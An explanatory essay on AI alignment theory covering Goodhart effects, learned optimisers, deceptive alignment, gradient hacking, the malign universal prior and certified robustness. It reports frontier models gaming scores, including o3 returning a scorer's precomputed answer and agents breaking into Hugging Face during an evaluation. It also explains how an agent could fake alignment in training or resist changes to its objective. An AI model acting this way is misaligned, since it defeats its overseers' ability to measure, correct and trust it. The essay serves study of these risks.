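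Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while barely diverging from the original model and being no more useful than it. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, optimising with a weak enough penalty on divergence produces very good results. They also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found the scores consistent with light tails. The theorem therefore supports the planner argument as a warning, but the measurements suggest that the reward models they tested did not have heavy-tailed errors. The paper notes that heavy tails are common in real-world data, so future sources of reward may well have them.

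In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) identify a different weakness. The starting model usually predicts what a trusted person would do, and a good predictor remains uncertain in situations it has never seen. Suppose it gives a 1% chance to a strange action that the person would never take. An agent that always takes this action adds a one-off log 100, or 4.6, to its divergence from the prediction. If it then repeats a simple pattern of behaviour, the predictor comes to assign that pattern a high probability, and each further step adds very little divergence. The agent can therefore stay close to the prediction while behaving very differently from the person.

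Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that systems at the time were too weak to show exactly this failure, but when they trained a language model, they found evidence that the theory may matter in practice. Their result is most relevant to the claim that an agent's learned habits will keep it away from bad plans. Habits learned by imitating people are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where a learned objective is also most likely to be wrong.

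### Reward hacking in frontier models

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined "specification gaming" as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compared it to a student copying someone else's homework to get the right answers without learning anything. When the objective is a reward, researchers usually call such behaviour reward hacking. It used to be mostly a curiosity in games and simulations, but the most capable language models now do it in realistic programming work.

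METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, it asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a faster version of a program. Instead, o3 found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of cheating was what the user had intended, o3 answered no every time.

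By 2026, models cheated often enough to make their abilities hard to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. The larger figure shouldn't be taken literally, because METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. Still, scoring that missed the cheating would have badly overestimated what the model could do.

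METR reported in August 2026 that a group of OpenAI agents, which had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, seemed motivated mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

These cases are evidence that ordinary training won't reliably produce agents with no interest in their own scores. They also suggest that a better understanding of what people want is not enough, since o3 could tell that its users would disapprove. An agent may be able to tell a diamond from a Liemond and still make Liemonds if its training rewarded them.

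These cases don't refute the critics' central claim, which is about how an agent with good values would plan. The scorers were outside the agents, and the critics had warned against training an AI to care about evaluations. But developers do train their models on such scores, because automatic scoring is cheap and works on tasks too long for people to check. The critics have described a kind of agent that would be safer, but so far nobody has shown how to train a highly capable agent of that kind.

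## Can a hostile optimiser arise inside the trained system?

Reward hacking exploits a score outside the model. A trained model might also have an objective of its own and search for ways to achieve it, in which case its developers would have unintentionally built a second optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues explain how this could happen. The learned optimiser they describe is a whole network that performs a search, not a small agent inside one.

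### When would training favour a search?

A network doesn't need to search to play tic-tac-toe, because a few fixed rules are enough for perfect play. Chess and Go have far too many positions for such rules to work. People built search into the leading programs for those games, and Hubinger and colleagues think a network that learned to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to do something similar internally.

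They explain the difference with a simple model. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation power and must prepare a network for N situations that each need a completely different response. It can spend this power on tuning the responses, or on building a search that supplies x bits of its own in whatever situation the network faces. If building the search costs f(x) bits, the total power applied to each situation is

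(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, suppose each bit of search takes 100 bits to build, and those bits could instead be used to tune fixed responses. With ten situations, each would get 10 bits of tuning but only one bit from search, so fixed responses are better. With 1,000 situations, each would get only 0.1 bits of tuning but still one bit from search. Search is therefore better when there are more than 100 situations. The model exaggerates search's advantage, because real situations have a lot in common and tuning for one usually helps with others.

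Search can also be a compact way to store good behaviour. Listing every turn in a long maze takes more information than describing a general method for solving mazes. If training is biased towards simple solutions, it might produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training a network to predict people could also produce search, because people make plans, and a network that can reason about their plans could use the same machinery to make its own.

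Gradient descent may still fail to find a search algorithm even when one would be useful. It changes the network a little at a time, so most steps towards the algorithm have to lower the loss, and an incomplete algorithm may not help. Developers can make learned search less likely by training on narrow tasks or penalising long computations. They can also build the search by hand and train the network only to supply the objective, although the learned objective may still be wrong in new situations.

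Researchers have found evidence that some transformers internally run something like gradient descent, a kind of search, while they process an input. Transformers seem to learn this easily because their attention layers, which compare each item in the input with earlier ones, already do very similar arithmetic.

Suppose the input contains two examples, in which 1 goes with 3 and 2 goes with 6, and asks what goes with 4. Gradient descent could fit the rule "multiply by w" to these examples. Starting from w = 0, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.2, one step gives w = 0.2 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 3, so the answer is 12. A simplified attention layer can multiply each example's output by how well its input matches the new one, add up the results and scale the total:

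0.2 × (3 × 1 × 4 + 6 × 2 × 4) = 12

The layer has done one step of gradient descent without changing any of the network's parameters. One writer had argued that explicit optimisation would be extremely hard for networks to learn, and withdrew the argument because of this evidence. But the clearest cases are small transformers trained on artificial problems, and the objective of their internal search was only to fit the examples in the input. A search over plans for changing the world would be much more worrying, and these experiments don't show that large models contain one.

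### Why would its objective differ from the loss?

Developers choose the loss but not what a learned optimiser searches for, because training only scores the network's outputs, and many different objectives can lead to the same outputs.

Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever a lamp is on. In training, the only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button, which takes effect after ten seconds. An agent that values light and an agent that values pressing buttons will both press the button as often as they can. Because of the delay, the timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, but training can't use this to favour the agent that values light, because the two agents behave identically.

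Hubinger and colleagues give several examples of how such an agent could later go wrong. A cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors might scatter the dust so that it can keep sweeping. If its objective is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner, it might empty a plant pot. A third robot's objective is to minimise the amount of matter that exists, and it cleans only because it wrongly believes that this destroys the dirt, so it would become less useful if it learned more physics.

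A substitute objective can even work better than the intended one, because it saves computation. A child who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce their chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect that complex tasks may favour objectives that are easy to pursue and usually produce what the developers want.

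More varied training can rule out some of these substitutes. There are about a million possible descriptions shorter than 20 bits, and each extra bit doubles that number, though one new situation can rule out many candidates at once. If each situation eliminated half of those left, 20 situations would be enough for a million. But finding situations in which the remaining objectives lead to different behaviour is hard when nobody knows what those objectives are.

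### Does evolution show that this will happen?

Like Soares, Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as a warning about training. They add that most organisms, such as plants, don't search for ways to pass on their genes but follow responses that evolution has tuned. Humans do plan, but for things like food and friendship. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, but they call it an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof.

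Pope objects that evolution shaped minds only indirectly. He compares genes to the code that sets up a training run, and the connections in a brain to a network's parameters. People don't inherit what their parents' brains learned, so each brain starts learning from scratch. Someone alive today is therefore a new system that learned from modern data, not one that was trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a modern one.

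People like ice cream because they eat it and find it rewarding. Their ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution couldn't have selected against liking it. In machine learning terms, the example shows only that rewarding a learner for a behaviour makes it repeat similar behaviour. Developers can see what their rewards encourage and adjust the rewards. They can also train a model on text that discusses human values, whereas early humans had no concept of genetic fitness.

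This is a good reason not to use human history to predict how often a trained model will misbehave in new situations. It doesn't refute the existence proof, because evolution still produced capable planners whose aims differ from what it selected for. Pope agrees with Soares that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. For example, a language model can be very good at predicting text without having that as a goal. But Pope doesn't think it follows that the network will relentlessly pursue some other goal.

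### Why good behaviour might not be reassuring

A learned optimiser might behave well in training because it has the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and illustrate it with an agent on a small grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent will make five trips, and its parameters can change after the first two but not after the last three.

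If the agent goes to B on the first trip, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two trips, training leaves its objective alone and it can go to B on the other three. An agent that wanted B and understood this would go to A for as long as training lasted. Someone who watched only the training trips couldn't tell it from an agent that valued A.

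This strategy makes sense only if the agent has an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, knows roughly what training selects for, and expects the threat of being changed to end. The second condition may be the easiest to meet. For example, a model that forecasts technology share prices might need news about AI that also helps it understand its own situation. Hubinger and colleagues are less sure when training would produce such a long-lasting objective, but they think the most plausible case is a task that requires planning across several episodes.

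If an agent did reach this state, more training might not help, because the agent would already behave as the loss requires and there would be almost no pressure on its objective to change. Hubinger and colleagues think this outcome is more likely than true alignment, partly because far more wrong objectives than right ones fit the training data. Counting objectives is weak evidence, however, because the theorems about clustered data show that gradient descent can be strongly biased towards one solution over others that fit equally well. With detailed labels, that bias is towards a robust solution. Nobody has a comparable theorem about the objectives of large models.

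The unprompted misbehaviour that METR described in OpenAI's models has a simpler explanation than a hidden objective they were waiting to act on. Training rewards high scores, so a model may learn to pursue them. These cases also don't show whether the networks search internally, because such models can compare plans in the text they write while working.

### Could a learned optimiser resist training?

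Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* (2019) also considers a case in which developers have a tool that detects deceptive reasoning but can use it only once, after training. A deceptive model that knew this might try to steer its own training so that the final model would behave the same way without any reasoning the tool could detect.

Hubinger's basic idea is that a model might protect its objective by performing very badly whenever that objective changed. Any small change to the objective, with the other parameters held fixed, would then raise the loss, so training would not change the objective. He acknowledges that training would probably remove this mechanism if it ever caused the model to fail, but thinks the model could avoid such failures.

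A critic who spent some time trying and failing to build simple gradient hackers argues that ideal gradient descent would destroy them. It adjusts every parameter that affects the loss, including those that detect a change in the objective and those that make the model fail in response. It also keeps no record of earlier losses, so a model can't protect itself from later changes by performing well now.

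To see how this works, let g be 0 when the model has its own objective and 1 when it has the intended one. Let c, which can't fall below 0, be the strength of the mechanism that punishes change:

loss = (1 − g)² + c × g²

Training starts with g = 0, c = 10 and a step size of 0.05. The first step moves g to 0.1, because the punishment has no slope at g = 0 and so doesn't affect that step. The punishment then keeps g at about 0.09. But the gradient for c is g², which is now positive, so every further step makes the punishment slightly weaker. After roughly 9,000 steps the punishment is gone, and g moves to 1.

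In this example, resistance only delays the change, but a real training run could end before the change was complete. The example also assumes that the loss is lower when the model has the intended objective. If a deceptive model already behaved perfectly, training would put no pressure on it to change, so it wouldn't need to resist.

The critic's claim covers only training on examples that the model's behaviour doesn't affect, so it excludes reinforcement learning. Practical training also departs from the ideal in ways that a gradient hacker might exploit, though the critic thinks developers could monitor most of them. The critic admits that the failure to build a gradient hacker by hand may reflect a lack of creativity. Hubinger proposes inspecting the model throughout training, which requires tools efficient enough to use repeatedly.

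If the critic is right, gradient descent is safer in this respect than some alternatives. Genetic algorithms, for instance, make random changes to candidate solutions and keep those that do well. They don't adjust every part of a solution in the direction that helps most, so a harmful part could survive more easily as long as the whole solution kept improving.

### Would an ideal search over programs be safe?

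Christiano's argument about the universal prior suggests that hostile optimisers could arise even in a perfect predictor. The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to shorter ones:

weight of a sequence = sum of 2^(−length in bits) over all programs that print it

A program ten bits shorter than another therefore gets about a thousand times the weight. To predict what comes after 0101, the predictor compares the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of the programs that print 01011. No computer can do this exactly, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that the method fails two plausible computability requirements for a universal predictor, and criticises the claim that it provides a theoretical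 ideal for machine learning.

The shortest program for a task may have unwanted properties. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, imagines a version of Python in which people have to type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. The shortest way to write a long program would be to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and add a command to run it. If this version had a security feature that ordinary Python lacks, almost none of the shortest programs would benefit from it.

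The universal prior ignores how long a program runs, so a very short program might simulate an entire universe. Intelligent beings could evolve there and realise that their universe was a simple program whose output might influence somebody's predictions. They could make that output predict accurately for years and then distort one prediction that mattered to them. The program wouldn't have to contain instructions for the deception, because the beings would plan it themselves.

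Xu tries to estimate the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading the output might take 16 bytes altogether, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. Xu thinks anyone making an important decision with the universal prior would have data containing at least a million bytes of information. If so, simulating a universe would add very little to the length of a program that fits the data. The estimate is highly speculative, since nobody knows which starting patterns would lead to intelligent life.

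### Could the simulated beings succeed?

The beings have to guess which part of their universe the program uses as its output and control that part, and they never find out whether they guessed correctly. In the discussion of *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, a critic argues that intelligence doesn't help, because no strategy can do better than the odds when the answer is unknowable. Christiano replies that the beings can try many possible outputs at once. An honest program that predicts what a camera on Earth will record also has to pick out that camera from everything else in the universe, and he thinks this takes more information than picking out something an advanced civilisation has made easy to find.

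*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, raises a different problem, which is that the beings couldn't understand the universal prior well enough to benefit from their influence over it. They live inside a computer program, so they can't calculate the prior or simulate anyone who uses it. At best, they could understand a practical approximation by simulating people who used it. But people who want answers in a reasonable time would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe is extremely slow, so the beings couldn't influence the approximation.

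A commenter compares the beings to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how the government decides whom to trust and exploit this without building a copy of the government. The commenter accepts that a predictor shouldn't have this problem if it makes the best possible use of its computing power, since no program inside it could predict better with the same amount, but the predictors people build are not that efficient.

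Cole Wyeth used to think the argument was wrong, but accepts in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that it has no obvious logical flaw. One reason is that the universal prior doesn't account for the fact that something in the world must be doing the predicting. Even so, Wyeth lists many conditions for an attack. The simulated universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. Their hypothesis would also lose probability as time passed without interference. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior isn't hostile in practice.

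The argument is therefore weak evidence about real neural networks, which don't search through all programs and can't run for billions of years. It is more relevant to finding a replacement for gradient descent. If Christiano is right, judging programs by their predictions and preferring the simplest wouldn't guarantee safety even with unlimited computing power. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that a more general argument can replace this one without relying on the universal prior.

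### Is the smallest circuit safe?

Since these hostile programs are short but slow, preferring fast programs might exclude them. Christiano posed this as a precise question about Boolean circuits, which are fixed networks of simple logic gates. Each gate computes only once, so a circuit with few gates does little computation. Hubinger and colleagues offer the hopeful "speculative conjecture" that the smallest circuit for a problem can't be a learned optimiser.

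Intuitively, a hostile circuit would need gates to work out that behaving well served its aims. Removing those gates while keeping the good behaviour should leave a smaller circuit, so the hostile one couldn't have been the smallest.

Hubinger later argued that this fails for at least some tasks. The smallest circuit may have to learn how to do a task while it runs, because storing every response in advance would take more gates. What it learns could be an optimiser with its own objective, as in ordinary training. The argument is incomplete because it assumes that the learning inside the circuit would produce a hostile optimiser, and it doesn't establish how many tasks are like this. Some circuits might avoid the problem by detecting which of a few tasks they face and using a stored method for it.

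Even if the conjecture were true for most tasks, nobody knows an efficient way to find the smallest circuit for a hard task. Developers could only encourage fast computation. Penalising computing time makes a learned optimiser less likely, but Hubinger and colleagues warn that if one arises anyway, the penalty favours an objective that takes less computation to pursue over the one the developers intended.

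## Can training be changed to give worst-case guarantees?

Ordinary training gives rare inputs almost no weight. One possible remedy is to keep gradient descent but change what it minimises, so that the inputs the model handles worst count most.

### Training on the worst input

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the highest loss that an attacker can cause by altering it within stated limits:

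minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in Δ of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct answer, δ is an alteration, and Δ is the set of alterations the attacker may make. For small photographs, Δ usually allows each colour value to change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, written 8/255. Researchers call this a min-max problem because it has a maximisation inside a minimisation.

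Training alternates between two steps. First, an inner search holds the parameters fixed and repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the loss, pulling it back whenever it leaves Δ. Gradient descent then changes the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. The nine rounds of attack and repair on KataGo used the same idea, with a trained opponent as the inner search.

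For a deep network, the inner search only approximates the worst alteration. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low worst-case loss. If the search always found the worst alteration, a low enough loss on every training example would guarantee correct answers under every alteration in Δ, but only for those examples.

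For example, suppose δ is a single number between −1 and 1, and the loss is 0.2 + 0.1δ except for a narrow spike near −0.8, where it reaches 5. A search that starts at 0 and moves uphill ends at δ = 1, where the loss is 0.3. Training then updates the model to reduce the loss at that point, and the spike remains.

An inner search that uses little compute can also lead to "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One method with a single-step search ended with 0% accuracy under attack when each colour value could change by 32/255. A ten-step search ended with 4%. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot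 See* (2026) describes a fast method that works well in only half the runs. Adding a safeguard prevented the collapse in all four runs on CIFAR-10, but accuracy under attack was still only about 50%.

### How robust are the best image classifiers?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary models. The leaderboard tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, where the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, the most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked images correctly. The best ordinary model, from around 2020, classified 99.5% of unaltered images correctly. Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026, but its newest robust models date from 2024.

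So the attacks still succeed on about a fifth of the images that the most robust model otherwise gets right. A stronger attack might succeed on more.

ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is harder. The 30 robust models for ImageNet average 73.1% on unaltered images and 46.7% under attack, even though the attacker may change each colour value by only 4/255. The best ordinary model gets 91.0% of unaltered images right, but some of its lead comes from differences in design. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the robust models score an average of 8.5 percentage points lower on unaltered ImageNet images and 7.6 points lower on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

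### Computing a bound instead of searching

Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, so if the bound is low, the worst-case loss is low too. The simplest way to compute such a bound is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value each unit in the network could have.

Consider a network with two inputs, p and q, and two units in each layer:

first layer: s = p + q and d = p − q + 10

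second layer: u = s + d − 10 and v = s − d + 10

Each unit is a ReLU, but every value here is positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. The network outputs "yes" if u is above 7. Both inputs are 5, and an attacker can move each by up to 1, so each lies between 4 and 6.

In the first layer, s ranges from 4 + 4 = 8 to 6 + 6 = 12, and d ranges from 4 − 6 + 10 = 8 to 6 − 4 + 10 = 12. These bounds are exact. In the second layer, interval arithmetic puts u between 8 + 8 − 10 = 6 and 12 + 12 − 10 = 14. Since 6 is below 7, interval arithmetic can't certify the answer.

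But the answer is safe, because substituting the first layer into the second gives u = 2p, which is always between 8 and 12. Interval arithmetic overestimates the range because it treats s and d as independent. They can't both equal 8, because q would have to be both 4 and 6.

The problem gets worse with depth. If we keep adding layers like these, with biases that keep every unit positive, the computed interval doubles in width at each layer, while the true range doubles only every second layer. After ten layers, the interval is 32 times as wide as the true range.

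Training can reduce this looseness. The bounds come from simple arithmetic on the parameters, so gradient descent can lower the bound on the loss directly and favour networks for which it is tight. This restricts what the network can compute and usually reduces its accuracy. Researchers measure the result by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a checking program can prove that the network answers correctly under every permitted change. The true robust accuracy lies between this and the accuracy under attack. Tests of certified training are still small in scale. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer network on small images, a setup chosen to match other recent work.

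In MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of knowledge that makes a calculation more trustworthy without adding any capability. It doesn't speed up the calculation, and people use it only to make sure that rounding errors are no larger than they assumed. He contrasted it with probability theory, which was central to how researchers discovered modern machine learning. If MIRI's findings turned out to be like interval arithmetic, he wanted to spread them as widely as possible.

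### Networks that can't magnify a change

Another kind of certificate uses the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. If the winning class is far enough ahead and L is small, no small change can alter the answer. Measuring changes by their ordinary straight-line length, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2)

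If L is 1 and the two scores are 3 and 1, no change shorter than 1.41 can alter the answer. Once L is known, computing this bound takes one run of the network.

Multiplying the layers' own constants gives a simple upper bound on L. This works for the network above, where each layer magnifies every change by exactly √2, so two layers magnify it by at most 2. At the original input, u is 10, which is 3 above the threshold, so no change shorter than 3/2 = 1.5 can alter the answer. The attacker's longest change moves both inputs by 1 and has length 1.41, so the certificate covers every change the attacker can make.

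In other networks the product is far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies p by 10 and q by 0.1, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave both unchanged, but the product of their constants is 100. Designers therefore often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. Each has a constant of exactly 1, so the bound doesn't grow with depth.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this approach to certify networks with up to 2 billion parameters. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million, and making them larger soon stopped helping. *LipNeXt* used a variant of gradient descent that keeps each matrix orthogonal, apart from small errors, which it corrects periodically. Making the network four times as wide raised its certified accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes from 22.9% to 30.0%.

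These results are further evidence against the strongest version of the claim about gradient descent, because it can produce large networks with proven worst-case bounds if their design limits how much they magnify changes. But the bounds cover only small changes. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, Hu and colleagues' larger ImageNet certificates cover changes of length 1. The RobustBench attacks on ImageNet are allowed to change every colour value in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph by 4/255, which is a change of length about 6.

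Language models pose a further problem because a transformer's attention layers multiply parts of the input by other parts. The result behaves a little like x², which gets steeper without limit as x grows, so standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed versions that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified for changes to the input as large as those convolutional networks can withstand.

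### The cost for agents

A limit on L applies in every direction, including those in which a system should respond strongly. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026) argue in *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization* that this is especially harmful for agents, which have to adapt their actions as their surroundings change.

Without such a limit, the inner search can become unstable. Near a peak, the loss is often approximately a constant minus (k/2) × (distance from the peak)², where k is the curvature. A gradient step of size η then multiplies the distance from the peak by 1 − ηk. If k is 5 and η is 0.1, the distance halves with every step. If k is 30, the factor is −2, so each step takes the search to the other side of the peak and twice as far away. The search then keeps missing the worst case, so the agent doesn't train on it.

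Mumcu and Yilmaz propose limiting the agent's sensitivity only in the directions that the inner search follows. They prove that this allows ordinary performance at least as good as applying the same limit in every direction. It also keeps the search stable, given additional smoothness assumptions and a small enough step size.

The paper's listed contributions are all theoretical, and the method doesn't certify the finished agent. The proof that the method allows more kinds of agent uses an example agent whose sensitivity is limited along the search's directions but greater in others. An attacker with a different aim could exploit that greater sensitivity if its aim led it in one of those other directions. The method therefore makes adversarial training more stable but keeps its main weakness of protecting only against what the search finds.

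### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier, including a transformer, without examining its parameters. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer can't change if an attacker moves the input by less than

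R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation s in every direction. With this noise added, the classifier gives its most common answer with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of the area under the curve lies below 1.28.

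For example, if s is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If the classifier is more consistent, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, R rises to 1.16.

Suppose there are only two possible answers. Cohen and colleagues derived the formula by finding the classifier that is easiest to fool among those that give answer A on 90% of the noisy copies. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the attack. For exactly 10% of the copies to fall beyond it, the boundary must be 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 from the input. If the attacker moves the input 0.3 towards it, 75% of the copies still get answer A. The vote becomes a tie only when the input reaches the boundary. Every other classifier that gives answer A on 90% of the copies is at least as hard to fool, so the proof requires no other information about the network.

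This generality also limits the certificate. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer. A larger guarantee would need more information about the classifier.

The probabilities also have to come from sampling. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 noisy copies to certify each image, and accepted up to a 0.1% chance that each certificate was wrong. One network removed most of the noise from each copy before another classified it. They trained the classifier on the noise that confused it most, so adversarial training helped to produce a certificate that such training couldn't have provided alone.

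Their largest radius on ImageNet was 3. With s = 1, the noise has a standard deviation equal to the full range from black to white, and certifying a radius of 3 requires the classifier to give the same answer on at least 99.87% of the noisy copies. A change of length 1 could alter one pixel by 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

The table compares some of the strongest results. "Length" is again the straight-line length of the change, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

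| Method | Images | Permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack, or certified | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, in Bunzel | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.3% | Failed attacks |
| Orthogonal network with 512 million parameters, by Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Length 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Proof |
| Orthogonal network with 2 billion parameters, by Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | Length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Proof |
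| Smoothing with 639 million parameters in two networks, by Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | Length 1 | 79% | 64% | Proof from samples |
| Smoothing with 639 million parameters in two networks, by Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | Length 3 | 68% | 29% | Proof from samples |

Smoothing looks much better on ImageNet, but Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so the 64% could easily be off by nine percentage points. Smoothing is also far slower, because each certificate takes thousands of runs of both networks. Still, results have improved substantially since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet images at length 1 and 12% at length 3.

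### Failures that nobody can trigger in training

An advanced system's worst failures may depend on inputs that its developers can't construct. Suppose a model would misbehave only if it saw the factors of an enormous number that nobody knows how to factor. No inner search could find that input, but somebody might eventually factor the number.

Christiano's essay *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance* considers adversarial training, interpretability and verification. Relaxed adversarial training combines some of these ideas. It penalises the model for internal states that would lead to failure if they occurred, so it doesn't require a complete input on which the model fails.

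For example, suppose a model should output x but instead outputs x + 5m, where m is an internal unit that equals 1 if the model has seen the factors and 0 otherwise. On every input the trainers can construct, m is 0, so the weight of 5 gets no gradient and ordinary training doesn't fix the flaw. But if the trainers set m to 1 by hand, which they can do without factoring the number, the output is off by 5 and gradient descent can shrink the weight to zero.

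In a real network, the trainers aren't told which unit matters, and the dangerous state may be a pattern across thousands of units. They also have to decide which internal states to consider. If they include states that no input can produce, they may make the model worse for no benefit. Interval arithmetic had a similar problem when it failed to certify a safe answer because it allowed an impossible combination of s and d. If the trainers leave out a state that can occur, the flaw may survive. Relaxed adversarial training therefore depends on understanding the model's internals well enough to recognise a dangerous state.

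Researchers have tested a simpler relative of the idea, latent adversarial training, on image classifiers and language models. Its inner search alters the network's internal activations instead of its input, so it can reach states that an input search might miss. The search is still incomplete, though, and gives no guarantee. Latent adversarial training also doesn't test the hardest part of the proposal, which is judging whether a state could occur and whether it would lead to disaster.

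In his comments on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Shah gave relaxed adversarial training as an example of avoiding a powerful adversary instead of defending against one. On this view, the aim is to remove dangerous tendencies during training, before the model is capable enough to exploit a weakness in the process.

### What if the optimiser leaves the stated set?

A proof about a set of inputs guarantees nothing outside that set, and someone has to choose the set. The choice can matter. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 47% for changes of up to 8/255 but 11% for changes of up to 32/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard using several measures of distance, and reports finding failures that the usual measure had missed.

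The set of changes that a guarantee covers can't always be made larger. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are a distance of 2 apart, no classifier can label both correctly and keep each label fixed for every change of length up to 1, because the picture halfway between them would need both labels. A larger set is therefore useful only if the correct answer stays the same throughout it, and distance alone doesn't determine whether it does.

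The certificates also show only that slightly altering a particular image won't change the model's answer, but an attacker who supplies the whole image can start from any image. They don't show that the answer is right, either. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong about every nearby image.

For language models and agents, it is hard even to define the set of allowed changes, because changing one word of a prompt can reverse the right answer, and rewording the whole prompt can leave its meaning the same. Mumcu and Yilmaz's formulation covers bounded changes to what an agent observes, such as a sudden rise in other agents' demand for a shared resource, which they explicitly distinguish from hostile text prompts.

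A planner creates the same difficulty by searching widely. Suppose a plan's true value and its score under the learned objective each change by at most 1 per unit of distance between plans. If people have checked a plan and its score is exactly right, the score of a plan 0.1 away can be off by at most 0.2, but the score of a plan 50 away could be off by 100. A search for the highest score favours overrated plans, and distant plans can be overrated the most. The bound is useful only if the planner stays close to plans that people have checked, but this rules out most of the new plans that would make a powerful planner useful.

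## Can a trained network be shown to be free of hidden flaws?

Certified bounds protect only against changes specified in advance. An alternative is to work out how a trained network produces its answers and look for flaws in the mechanism. This approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes as aiming to understand the computations behind a network's capabilities.

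### From opaque networks to readable code

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger wrote that Olah, then an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, hoped to turn a trained network into code that people can read. This would be roughly the reverse of compilation, which turns readable code into instructions for a machine. The resulting code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network.

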